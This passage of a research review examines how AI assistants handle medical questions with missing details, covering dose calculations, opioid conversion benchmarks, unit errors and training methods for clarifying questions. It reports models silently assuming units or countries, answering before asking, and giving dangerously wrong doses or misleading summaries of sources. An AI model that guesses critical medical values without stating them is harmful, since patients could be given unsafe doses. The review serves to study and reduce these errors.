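To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's first message contained only part of the information needed to identify the condition. In 7 of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, with or without being asked by the model. In the other 9, the participant added none. These participants probably didn't realise that the missing details mattered. They had the whole scenario in writing, so they hadn't forgotten or overlooked them.

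The models made mistakes as well. In two conversations, a model started with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the user gave more details. Two participants described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words and got opposite advice, one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. One model recommended calling part of an American phone number and then "Triple Zero", the Australian emergency number, though everyone in the trial lived in Britain. The model assumed a country without saying so, much as a model might assume a glucose unit, but a British user would probably notice the wrong country.

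The three models are now old, and a newer one might ask more questions. The participants were also only acting as patients, and someone with a real headache has more reason to describe it fully, though pain and worry could make that harder. The scenarios tested diagnosis and the choice of care, so the trial provides no direct evidence about units or doses.

Bean and colleagues repeated the trial with language models playing the participants. These simulated users did better than the real ones, and their results were only weakly related to how real people did. This casts doubt on many of the other tests in this section. MT-InfoSeek and ClarifyCodeBench also use programs or models to supply the replies, so a model that does well on them may do much worse when people reply.

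### Would people give the right answer if asked?

The seven participants who added symptoms later don't settle whether people supply information when asked, because Bean and colleagues counted those who answered a question together with those who volunteered the symptoms. The paracetamol example still relies on guesses that 5% of replies would be wrong and that half of parents would check a stated assumption against the label.

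Users can probably report a unit more easily than a symptom, because they can copy it from the meter. The strength of a medicine is printed on the bottle, although a parent could easily copy the bottle's volume in millilitres instead. Questions that rely on memory, such as what dose the doctor prescribed, are riskier.

The trial also suggests a risk with conditional answers, which leave the user to choose the right case. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 medical conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants' final lists were only slightly better, at 38.7%, so people were barely able to pick out the good suggestions. They should do much better at choosing between "if your meter shows mg/dL" and "if it shows mmol/L", provided they read both options, because that requires only a look at the meter, not the medical judgement needed to choose between diagnoses.

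Some participants noticed the model's mistake and corrected it, which suggests that stating an assumption can work for some people. They could do this because the mistake was visible, whereas a parent would have to check the bottle to notice that the model had assumed the wrong strength. To measure how many parents check, researchers could give them bottles of different strengths, randomly assign them to receive a clarifying question, a stated assumption or a conditional answer, and measure how much they pour. Yin and colleagues have already run similar trials with labels and syringes.

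Flashman (2026), of the charity Patient Safety Learning, responds to the Oxford results in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation* by arguing that the public needs to learn how to use these tools. Teaching people to mention their age, medicines and other illnesses would probably help. Such teaching is less likely to help with units, because someone who has only seen one kind of glucose meter has no reason to think the unit needs mentioning, though they can read it off the screen if the assistant asks.

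## Once the units are known, do models calculate doses correctly?

An assistant asked how many units make 0.25 mg of semaglutide should first ask for the concentration. If the label says 2.5 mg/mL, the answer is 10 units. Misplacing the decimal point by one place can turn that into 100 units, which fills a 1 mL syringe and is ten times the intended dose. Asking a clarifying question or stating an assumption doesn't protect the user if the assistant then gets the calculation wrong.

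Most models can divide 0.25 by 2.5. In harder calculations, they often make mistakes before the arithmetic, when they choose a formula or conversion ratio, or take a value from a patient's notes.

### Switching between opioids

Doctors sometimes switch a patient from one opioid painkiller to another, for example because of side effects. They calculate the new dose from the ratio of the two drugs' strengths. Too high a dose can stop the patient's breathing, and too low a dose leaves them in pain.

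Marton, Corpman and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-engineering improves clinical safety of large language models for opioid equipotency conversion*, tested 13 commercial models on converting doses between opioids. They wrote fictional cases of patients changing opioids and worded each case four ways, without altering the clinical situation. They also asked for conversions between pairs of opioids at random doses, equivalent to 5–120 mg of morphine a day. Each query was independent, so no model could refer to its earlier answers.

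The team compared the answers with doses from reference standards. An answer was in the tight band if it was 0.85–1.15 times the expected dose, and in the broad band if it was 0.6–1.7 times. For an expected dose of 12 mg a day, the tight band is 10.2–13.8 mg and the broad band is 7.2–20.4 mg. The broad band is generous because it accepts a 70% overdose.

Without help, generally few of the models' answers fell within the tight band. For any one pair of opioids, each model used about the same wrong ratio each time, though the ratios varied widely between models and between pairs. This suggests that arithmetic wasn't the main problem, because a model that multiplied badly would be wrong by a different amount each time. It also means that asking the same model again is unlikely to expose the mistake.

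In the fictional cases, wording explained 76% of the variance in answers to the same scenario. A doctor who rephrases a question may therefore get a different dose for the same patient. The percentage doesn't show how far apart the doses were, since wording could explain most of a small variation. Perhaps the wording affects which ratio a model recalls, and the model then applies it consistently.

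Marton and colleagues then added reference tables and explanations of the units to the prompt. Accuracy improved significantly, and over half of the models got a high proportion of their morphine-equivalent conversions into the tight band, though a good number still fell short. A table also doesn't help a model notice that a question is incomplete. In DoseBench, Kousar and colleagues found that drug facts made most models worse at noticing missing information.

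### The conversion ratio is a hidden parameter

A question about switching opioids can include both drugs, the dose, the unit and the route but not the conversion ratio, which varies between published tables. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for example, listed hydromorphone as 4 times as strong as morphine in 2016 and 5 times as strong in 2022. For someone who takes 60 mg of morphine a day, the first ratio gives 15 mg of hydromorphone and the second gives 12 mg. If the second is the reference, 15 mg is 1.25 times the expected dose and falls outside the tight band. Some of the models' "wrong" ratios may therefore have come from a different table.

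Doctors also usually start the new opioid 25–50% below the calculated dose, because tolerance to one opioid carries over only partly to another. If an assistant answers "12 mg", the doctor can't tell whether it has already made this reduction. If it hasn't, the starting dose should be 6–9 mg.

A clarifying question is less useful for a conversion ratio than for a missing unit, because a patient can read mmol/L off a meter but has no similar way to find the right ratio. A doctor may know which conversion table the hospital uses, so an assistant for doctors could ask, or the hospital could put the table in the prompt. Otherwise the assistant should state the ratio beside the dose so that a pharmacist could check it in seconds, as in "12 mg a day, at 5 mg of morphine to 1 mg of hydromorphone, before any reduction for tolerance".

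### Where medical calculations go wrong

MedCalc-Bench is a set of about a thousand patient notes, each with a question that one of 55 standard medical calculators can answer. A numerical answer originally counted as right if it was within 5% of the correct value. In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) looked at how the models reached their answers. They first removed 108 faulty cases. In some of these, the question asked for a heart measurement in seconds but the answer key gave it in milliseconds.

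The team then used another language model to check the formula, the values taken from the note, the arithmetic and the final answer separately. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%. Stricter rounding rules may explain part of the drop, but some answers had been right only by luck.

In one case, a patient had a sodium level of 127 mmol/L and a glucose of 527 mg/dL. High glucose lowers the sodium reading, and the question asked for a correction by a formula that Hillier published in 1999:

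corrected sodium = 127 + 0.024 × (527 − 100) = 137.2

The model calculated corrected sodium as 127 + 0.016 × 527 = 135.4, which passed under the 5% rule. Its multiplication was correct, but it left out the "− 100" and used 0.016, the coefficient from an older correction. The formula also works only with glucose in mg/dL. Entering the same glucose level in mmol/L, about 29, would give a corrected sodium of 125, lowering the value when the correction should raise it.

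Wang and colleagues also labelled the errors by type. This table gives the labels for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, first when it reasoned step by step without tools and then when it had a library of formulas and ran its calculations as code:

| Type of error | Without tools | Share of labels | With formulas and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or invented formula | 757 | 31% | 170 |
| Arithmetic | 426 | 17% | 74 |
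| Required value missing from the calculation | 308 | 13% | 131 |
| Clinical finding misinterpreted | 305 | 12% | 223 |
| Wrong value taken from the note | 301 | 12% | 237 |
| Unit conversion | 204 | 8% | 83 |
| Adjustment for sex, age or similar | 148 | 6% | 43 |
| Rounding | 11 | 0.4% | 22 |

These are shares of all the labels, not of the wrong answers, because one answer could have several labels. A language model assigned the labels, and its agreement with medical experts was around 75% for most error types. A larger model than the one tested would make fewer errors, and the mix of error types would probably be different.

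A typical unit error is entering a creatinine of 134 µmol/L, unconverted, into a formula that needs mg/dL. The correct value is about 1.5 mg/dL, so the input is 88 times too large. The 8% share understates the role of units, because Wang and colleagues counted a value copied with the wrong unit as an extraction error.

The formula library alone cut unit errors from 204 to 107, while code alone cut them only to 181. Many of these errors therefore seem to happen because the model lacks information about which unit the formula needs. Code can't correct this, because it runs the same arithmetic whatever unit a number is in.

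### What calculators fix and what they leave

A more recent paper, *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026), tested calculators written by a language model on 1,100 cases from a corrected version of the same benchmark. GPT-5.5 looked up the rules for each of the 55 calculators and wrote a program to apply them. It tried each program on eight example cases and had up to four rounds to repair it. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then read each patient's note and filled in the values, and the program calculated the result.

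This system got 86.7% of the cases right. The same small model got 69.5% when it produced the answer itself after similar training, and 62.7% with only a worked example to follow. The rules also mattered, since the system's accuracy fell to 73.3% when GPT-5.5 wrote the programs from memory, without looking anything up or making repairs.

Zhong and colleagues examined the 146 wrong answers. In 80 of them, the small model had extracted at least one value incorrectly from the patient's note. One patient was taking atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug, but the note didn't mention high cholesterol. The model recorded that the patient didn't have it, so the patient's heart risk score came out as 4 instead of 5. The model extracted 97.5% of all values correctly, but each calculator needs about six values, and one error can make the result wrong.

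In the other 66 cases, the values were right and the error was in the program or the form of its answer. One program for converting doses between steroids searched the drug's name for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone", which contains the same letters, so it treated hydrocortisone as cortisone. A patient on 162.935 mg of hydrocortisone should have got 6.03 mg of dexamethasone, but the program calculated 4.89 mg, about 19% too little.

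The program would make this mistake for every patient on hydrocortisone, and the eight example cases hadn't exposed it. An error in a calculator is easier to fix than one in a model, because someone can read the code and correct it once, but until then the wrong results look as precise as correct ones.

Whether 19% matters depends on the drug. *Don't stop the heart*, an analysis of how language models dose potassium, warns that even small errors can cause fatal heart rhythms. A margin of error that is acceptable for one medicine could be dangerous for another, so a single accuracy figure for dosing is hard to interpret.

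### Models against nurses

Models have also outscored experienced paediatric nurses. *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?*, a 2025 study that Harp summarises for JournalFeed, gave nine questions on children's doses to 101 nurses and several models. ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.0 answered all nine correctly, while the nurses averaged 93.1%. The models took 16 to 75 seconds, and the nurses averaged 27 minutes.

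Nine questions are too few to show that a model is reliable. A model that was right only 72% of the time would get all nine right about once in twenty tries. But the result is good evidence that a person with a calculator isn't a perfect safeguard either. Harp points out that nurses on a chaotic ward would probably do worse than they did on the survey.

The study doesn't contradict the opioid results. Once a nurse has the child's weight, the dose per kilogram and the concentration, the rest is multiplication and division, which these models already did well in 2025. Converting a dose from one opioid to another also requires a conversion ratio, which the model has to remember or look up. The first difficulty Harp lists for these calculations on a ward is whether the dose is per day or per dose, which is a missing value rather than an arithmetic problem.

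### AI tools for doctors

OpenEvidence is a medical search tool used by almost two-thirds of American doctors, according to the company. It bases its answers on published research, which should help with the choice of reference. Pharmacists and a librarian at the University of Wisconsin–Madison tested it with specific questions about drug treatment. According to UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026), it made dosing errors for a heart medicine, including recommending a dangerously high dose. When asked about managing a miscarriage, it summarised research that didn't apply.

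WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a note from Wisconsin's health librarians, highlights errors the tool made when summarising its sources, a problem earlier studies had largely overlooked. A doctor who sees a citation beside a dose may not open it, so a bad summary can be worse than no source. A test with hand-picked questions shows that these errors happen but not how often.

The paper was out by June, and OpenEvidence has since released three new models. Bruce (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that the company's Darwin model scored 100% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The new models may well get the heart medicine dose right now, but an exam score is weak evidence of that because MedQA doesn't test whether a tool summarises the right study correctly.

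In October 2026, Doximity, which competes with large AI companies in healthcare, announced that its new dose-checking tool had outperformed general-use AI models, which it said made many dosing errors. *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) calls this the company's latest attempt to stand out as those larger companies enter the field. Doximity sells AI software to more than 190 health systems and competes largely on clinical reliability (Landi, 2026, *Doximity expands clinical AI footprint to more than 190 health systems*). The opioid study independently found that general models get doses wrong, but Doximity's comparison is a poor guide to how often, because the company sells the winning tool.

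The two companies also disagree about NOHARM, a test of medical AI that Fortune (2026) covered in July. Doximity's chatbot came first, and OpenEvidence disputed its score. Across all the systems, 76.6% of the harmful errors were omissions. A reply can therefore give the right number of millilitres and still be unsafe, for instance if it leaves out how long to wait before the next dose.

### Arithmetic, references and missing values

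The earlier paracetamol example, 4.7 mL of the 32 mg/mL liquid for a 10 kg child at 15 mg/kg, shows how the causes differ.

| Source of the error | Example | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 47 mL, from a misplaced decimal point | A calculator |
| Choice of reference | 3.1 mL, from a guideline that gives 10 mg/kg | An agreed, up-to-date drug reference |
| Misread value | 2.1 mL, from taking 10 kg as 10 lb | A more careful reading of the message |
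| Missing value | 4.7 mL from a bottle that contains 100 mg/mL | The label, through the user |

Arithmetic errors are the easiest of these to fix. In Wang and colleagues' test, the formula library and code together removed 83% of them. The wrong opioid ratios, the wrong sodium coefficient and probably many of the unit errors come from the reference, and a good table or formula library prevents most of them. The missed cholesterol diagnosis came from a misreading, which code and better references do little to prevent.

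None of these tests shows how models respond when a value is missing. The benchmark questions are meant to have one correct answer, and audits treated cases that couldn't be calculated as faults in the benchmark. In those cases, an assistant should ask the user for the missing information.

A calculator that won't run while a required box is empty could catch a missing value, but only if the model leaves the box empty. Zhong and colleagues told their model to leave a box empty when the note didn't support a required value, but to enter "false" for any yes-or-no finding the note didn't mention. That rule is sensible for a doctor's full notes. But a parent in a chat may not think to mention a liver problem, and entering "false" would then be a silent default. Entering "mg/dL" as the unit when the message says only "25" would also be a silent default.

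## Why do models answer before asking, and what changes that?

Many models can recognise that a question is ambiguous, but they rarely ask for clarification unless encouraged to. Researchers have blamed the ratings developers use in training, benchmarks that give no credit for asking, and training text dominated by one country's units. The evidence is strongest for the ratings and weakest for the training text.

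### Ratings of single replies

Developers often train chat models by having raters rank several possible next replies in a conversation, then making the preferred kind more likely. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this discourages questions. A rater might compare "Your blood sugar is dangerously low, so take 15 g of glucose" with "Does your meter show mg/dL or mmol/L?" The first looks complete, while the question seems unhelpful because the rater never sees the answer that would follow it.

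*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) found some support for this in UltraFeedback, a synthetic set of ranked replies. Questions appeared in 13.77% of preferred replies and 18.35% of rejected ones. The count covers all questions, so it would include offers such as "Would you like another example?"

The same study trained a small model, Mistral 7B, on these preferences and compared it with human supporters in emotional support conversations. As training went on, the timing of the model's clarifying questions matched the humans' less and less (a correlation of −0.78). The model asked them in 0.47% of replies before preference training and 0.93% after, a difference within the margin of error, while the humans asked them in 3.05%. This is better evidence that preference training worsens the timing of questions than that it makes them rarer.

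Training models on different preferences can reverse their habit of answering before asking. In *It Depends* (2025), a model tried to answer about 92% of ambiguous cases before preference training. Afterwards, 60% of its replies were clarifying questions.

Telling a model to ask questions is simpler but less precise. When *Grounding Gaps* added such an instruction, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 42% of replies, compared with 28% for humans. It asked few clarifying questions, and those came in the wrong places. The checklist in DoseBench also made some models call too many questions ambiguous.

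### Benchmarks that reward a guess

Suppose a test gives one mark for the expected answer and nothing for any other reply. If a blood sugar of 25 is equally likely to be in mg/dL or mmol/L, guessing the unit earns half a mark on average, while asking earns none. A developer who picks training methods by such scores will tend to keep the ones that produce guesses.

Most medical benchmarks supply the whole case, so they don't test how models handle missing information. *MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of removing one kind of information at a time. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points without laboratory results, 16.6 without imaging and 7.2 without symptoms.

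Some newer benchmarks score the questions models ask. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) found that accurate models don't always have a good policy for asking questions. Llama 4 Scout, for example, usually worked out what the user meant but took too many turns. Accuracy is therefore an incomplete measure. It is still only an inference, however, that accuracy scores taught models to guess.

### The units in training text

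Models mostly use whichever unit is customary for the subject. Bui, Park and colleagues (2025), in *On Generalization across Measurement Systems*, tested seven open models. When free to choose, the models always gave food prices per kilogram for countries that use kilograms and per pound for the United States. They gave distances between American cities in miles 73% of the time and national income in US dollars 80% of the time. If American text simply dominated training, the models should have preferred American units everywhere.

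Models are also less accurate in other units. Bui and colleagues scored estimates by percentage error, where 100 is perfect. For food prices in countries that use kilograms, Llama 3.3 70B scored 57 per kilogram but 29 per pound. Step-by-step reasoning removed most of the loss in accuracy in the largest models but raised costs by 180–300%, and smaller models still did badly. Asking in Korean didn't fix the poor answers in Korean units.

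The study didn't include medical units, and it tested which unit a model writes, not how it interprets a number without one. If the pattern carries over, a model will read a blood sugar of 25 with no unit in whichever unit is usual in English text about blood sugar, and mentioning Sydney should change which unit it assumes. Different versions of ChatGPT have chosen different units for the 25, so the convention can't be very strong.

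### Training on what happens next

Zhang, Knox and Choi trained a model to favour the first reply, either a clarifying question or a direct answer, that led the most users to the answer they wanted. They started with trivia questions that have one or more acceptable answers, and treated each answer as the one a different user intended. For each trivia question, the model produced six possible clarifying questions and one direct answer. A simulated user replied to each clarifying question, and the model then answered. The researchers counted how many users got the answer they wanted from each first reply, and ties went to the direct answer.

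Suppose ten people write "25" for their blood sugar, five with meters that read in mg/dL and five with meters that read in mmol/L. A direct answer suits five of them, while asking for the unit suits all ten, so asking is preferred. If all ten write "100", both replies suit everyone, and the direct answer is preferred in a tie.

This table gives the results on a 0–100 scale (F1), which rewards finding every user's answer without adding wrong ones:

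| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained on examples | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, then trained on ratings of single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, then trained on later turns | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on later turns | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Ratings of single replies did little to identify useful questions, which fits the suspected cause. The training improved these small models' questions much more than their decisions about when to ask. The Llama 2 version agreed with human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% expected from random choices.

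This method also counts every wrong answer equally, which is a serious problem for doses. In the earlier paracetamol example, 98% of parents have an ordinary bottle, so "4.7 mL" is right for that 98%. If 5% of parents misreport the label, only 95% get the right volume when the model asks. The method would therefore train the model not to ask, even though answering without asking had ten times the expected loss. To prevent this, a developer would have to weight each error by its harm.

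*When and What to Ask* (2026) penalises answering too early most heavily, with a reward of −2. A wrong final answer gets −1, and a question that asks for none of the missing information gets −0.8. A question that asks for all of it earns 1, and one that asks for only some earns 0.8, which encourages the model to ask for the weight, strength and last dose together. But the penalties are fixed, so a dangerous mistake is penalised as much as a trivial one.

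In later work, *CollabLLM* (2025) scores a reply by its simulated effect on the rest of the conversation, and *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards each question for the information it yields.

*When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) compares several training methods on requests that could refer to more than one thing, some of which take three questions to settle. A model trained on worked examples stopped at the right point in 66.7% of the three-question cases. A reinforcement learning method called BACE raised this to 83.3%, but did slightly worse when two questions were needed. Another, ArCHer, reached 34.2%, and in most of its mistakes the model answered one question too soon. In the syrup example, a model that stopped one question short might never ask about the strength.

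### Simulated users who answer too well

A simulated user can usually answer a clarifying question correctly, but a real person who has misread a bottle will give a wrong answer. Zhang, Knox and Choi gave their simulator the answer that each user wanted and discarded any reply that contained it, but a reply could still hint at it. Such hints may help explain why the trained models also improved on questions with only one answer, where Llama 3's score rose from 31.2 to 42.9.

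Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether such training helps real people. They trained copies of a small assistant with different simulated users, and 283 participants compared the results. The copy trained with a language model playing the user beat the original assistant 51% of the time, no better than chance. The copy trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages won 58% of the time. In a separate automated test, the choice of simulator made little difference to maths and coding, so the benefit for dose questions could be smaller.

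Making simulated users less forthcoming during training isn't enough to help an assistant serve uncommunicative users. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained an assistant that received only part of each simulated user's reply. It served uncommunicative users no better than an assistant trained with ideal simulated users.

Models can also be trained to ask questions that people can answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026) rewarded questions about programming tasks for being relevant and for being ones a user could realistically answer. Its small model matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. For a medicine, this training would favour "What strength is printed on the label?" over "What dose did the doctor intend?"

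### Finding the fact that separates the answers

A model can also leave the choice of question to a separate program. Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues (2026), in *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries*, built one around a knowledge graph, a database of medical concepts and the links between them, such as "bronchitis can cause a cough". For a question about symptoms, it works like this:

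1. A language model picks out the symptoms in the message, and the program looks them up in the graph.
2. The program lists up to eight diagnoses that fit.
3. For each symptom not yet mentioned, it calculates how much a yes-or-no answer should narrow the list.
4. The language model puts the most useful symptom into a plain question.
5. The program removes every diagnosis that conflicts with the reply, then returns to step 3.
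6. It stops when one diagnosis remains, when no question would help, or after five questions. A second language model then writes the answer from everything the patient has said.

Step 3 measures uncertainty with entropy, H = −Σ b(h) log₂ b(h), where b(h) is the weight on diagnosis h. Eight equally weighted diagnoses have an entropy of 3 bits. A question that splits them four and four reduces this to 2 bits, a gain of 1 bit. A question that separates one diagnosis from the other seven reduces it to about 2.46 bits on average, a gain of only 0.54 bits.

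Abbasian and colleagues tested this on 1,034 cases from 451 synthetic patients, with about half of the symptoms hidden. These are average accuracies across five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8:

| What the model had to get right | Direct answer | After questions |
|---|---|---|
| Broad category of illness | 79.1% | 89.5% |
| Diagnostic code group | 35.4% | 79.5% |
| Exact name of the diagnosis | 3.5% | 66.0% |

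Rephrasing the question without adding information barely changed the results, so the new facts mattered more than clearer wording. But the last row overstates the benefit, because answers had to match the reference name word for word and only the models in the questioning system had a list of candidate names to choose from. Always answering "viral sinusitis" would have scored 29%, far more than the direct answers did. The gain of about ten points in the first row is a more cautious estimate.

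In a second test, the system had to find out the patient's health condition before judging whether a food was safe. Accuracy was 0.8 to 10.5 points higher than with direct answers. The paper's abstract presents this as a comparison with incomplete questions, but according to its methods section, the direct prompts included the condition. The test shows that asking questions can recover missing information, but not how much harm the omission did. Gemini 3.1 Pro also approved more unsafe foods after asking questions, 26 of 186 compared with 5 when it answered directly.

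The system asked an average of six questions per food, and sometimes asked eleven. An open question such as "Do you have any medical conditions or allergies, or are you pregnant?" would probably have revealed most of the conditions sooner. The simulated patients also answered from the complete record, whereas a real patient could mistakenly answer "no" and permanently rule out the right diagnosis.

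For doses, a graph of products and strengths could keep a model from overlooking the concentrated drops. But the program would need a different way to choose questions, because entropy doesn't measure harm. Distinguishing a 48 mg/mL liquid from a 50 mg/mL one gains as much information as distinguishing 32 mg/mL from 100 mg/mL, but the difference between 48 and 50 mg/mL changes the volume in the paracetamol example by only 0.1 mL.

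### How MedClarify chooses its questions

MedClarify works without a prepared graph. A language model lists the possible diagnoses with a confidence score for each, then writes questions that might rule out the leading one, support a less likely one or explore something new. The system picks the question with the highest expected information gain. It treats related diagnoses, such as two kinds of pneumonia, as partly the same, so it doesn't waste questions on fine distinctions. Replies shift the scores instead of eliminating diagnoses, which should make one wrong reply less damaging. But the model writes the list and can leave out the dangerous diagnosis.

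Wong and colleagues tested the method on 469 cases with most of the clinical information hidden. It was 26.9 percentage points more accurate than a single direct answer, but only 5.7 points more accurate than the same model asking ordinary follow-up questions, so most of the improvement came from asking questions at all. With GPT-5.1, the advantage over ordinary questions on one set of cases was 2.3 points.

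MedClarify asked about nine questions per case and the ordinary version asked nearly ten, again with simulated patients. In one example, a man has had severe lower chest pain for an hour, and MedClarify reaches the right diagnosis, acute pancreatitis, after ten questions. A public assistant should tell him to call an ambulance before asking any questions.

### Detecting vague questions inside the model

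Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Ambiguity*, looked for signs of ambiguity in a model's internal activity. They first built CV-MedBench by having a language model rewrite clear medical exam questions as vague ones. The rewrites left out details, replaced specific terms with general ones or introduced mild contradictions. Human reviewers agreed more than 95% of the time that the rewrites kept the original topic and were ambiguous.

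The team then recorded the numbers inside each model after it had read a question but before it answered. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. A question scoring above 0.5 counts as ambiguous. Given one vague and one clear question, the probe scored the vague one higher 89% to nearly 100% of the time, depending on the model and test set. Asking the model itself whether a question was ambiguous worked much less well.

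When the probe flagged a question, the researchers replaced it with the original clear version, as if the user had clarified it perfectly. Accuracy rose by an average of 9.48 percentage points across four open models, with gains ranging from 4.8 to 17.5 points. This is close to the most that clarification could achieve on these questions, because no real user would supply an exam writer's full description.

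The near-perfect detection may also be partly due to style. A language model rewrote questions to produce all the vague ones, so the probe might have learned to recognise the rewriting as well as the missing information. It would be useful to test whether the probe can distinguish "My blood sugar is 25" from "My blood sugar is 100", since both are equally short and plain.

A high score doesn't show which value is missing either. In the paper's example, someone asks how to treat an itchy rash, and the system requests their age, symptoms, medical history, medicines and recent exposures all at once. The probe also requires access to the model's internals, so a company building an app on someone else's closed model couldn't use it.

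### Unit fields, photographs, records and calculators

An app can sometimes collect the missing value without relying on the model to notice that it's missing.

| Measure | What it could supply | Tested? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required unit field | The unit of a reading | Apparently not in an AI assistant | The user accepts a preselected unit |
| Photograph of the product | Strength and formulation | Apparently not for missing dose details | A blurred label or the wrong bottle |
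| Connected health record or device | Weight, conditions, medicines or recent readings | Proposed by Abbasian and colleagues, not tested | Out-of-date or incomplete data |
| Calculator | The result, once the values are known | Yes, on patient notes | A guessed value in an empty box |

A required unit field is easy to add and would make the unit of the 25 clear before the number reached the model. The field should start blank, because a preselected "mg/dL" would repeat the mistake of the pharmacy systems that defaulted to teaspoons. But it works only in apps with a set place to enter a reading, and most people type into an open chat box.

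A photograph of the label saves the parent from copying the strength or confusing it with the volume of the bottle. The assistant should still repeat what it has read, as in "The label says 100 mg/mL. Is this the bottle you're using?"

Abbasian and colleagues suggest that an assistant could look for a missing fact in a health record or wearable device and ask the patient only if it isn't there. The patient would then have fewer questions to answer, and a connected glucose meter could send the unit with every reading. But records can be out of date. If a baby's record says 6 kg and the baby now weighs 9 kg, an assistant that doses paracetamol at 15 mg/kg would recommend 90 mg instead of 135 mg. The assistant should therefore show when the weight was recorded and ask whether it's still right.

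Calculators and reference tables make answers more accurate once the inputs are known, but they don't show when a child last had paracetamol at home. The health record probably doesn't either, so the assistant still has to ask the parent.
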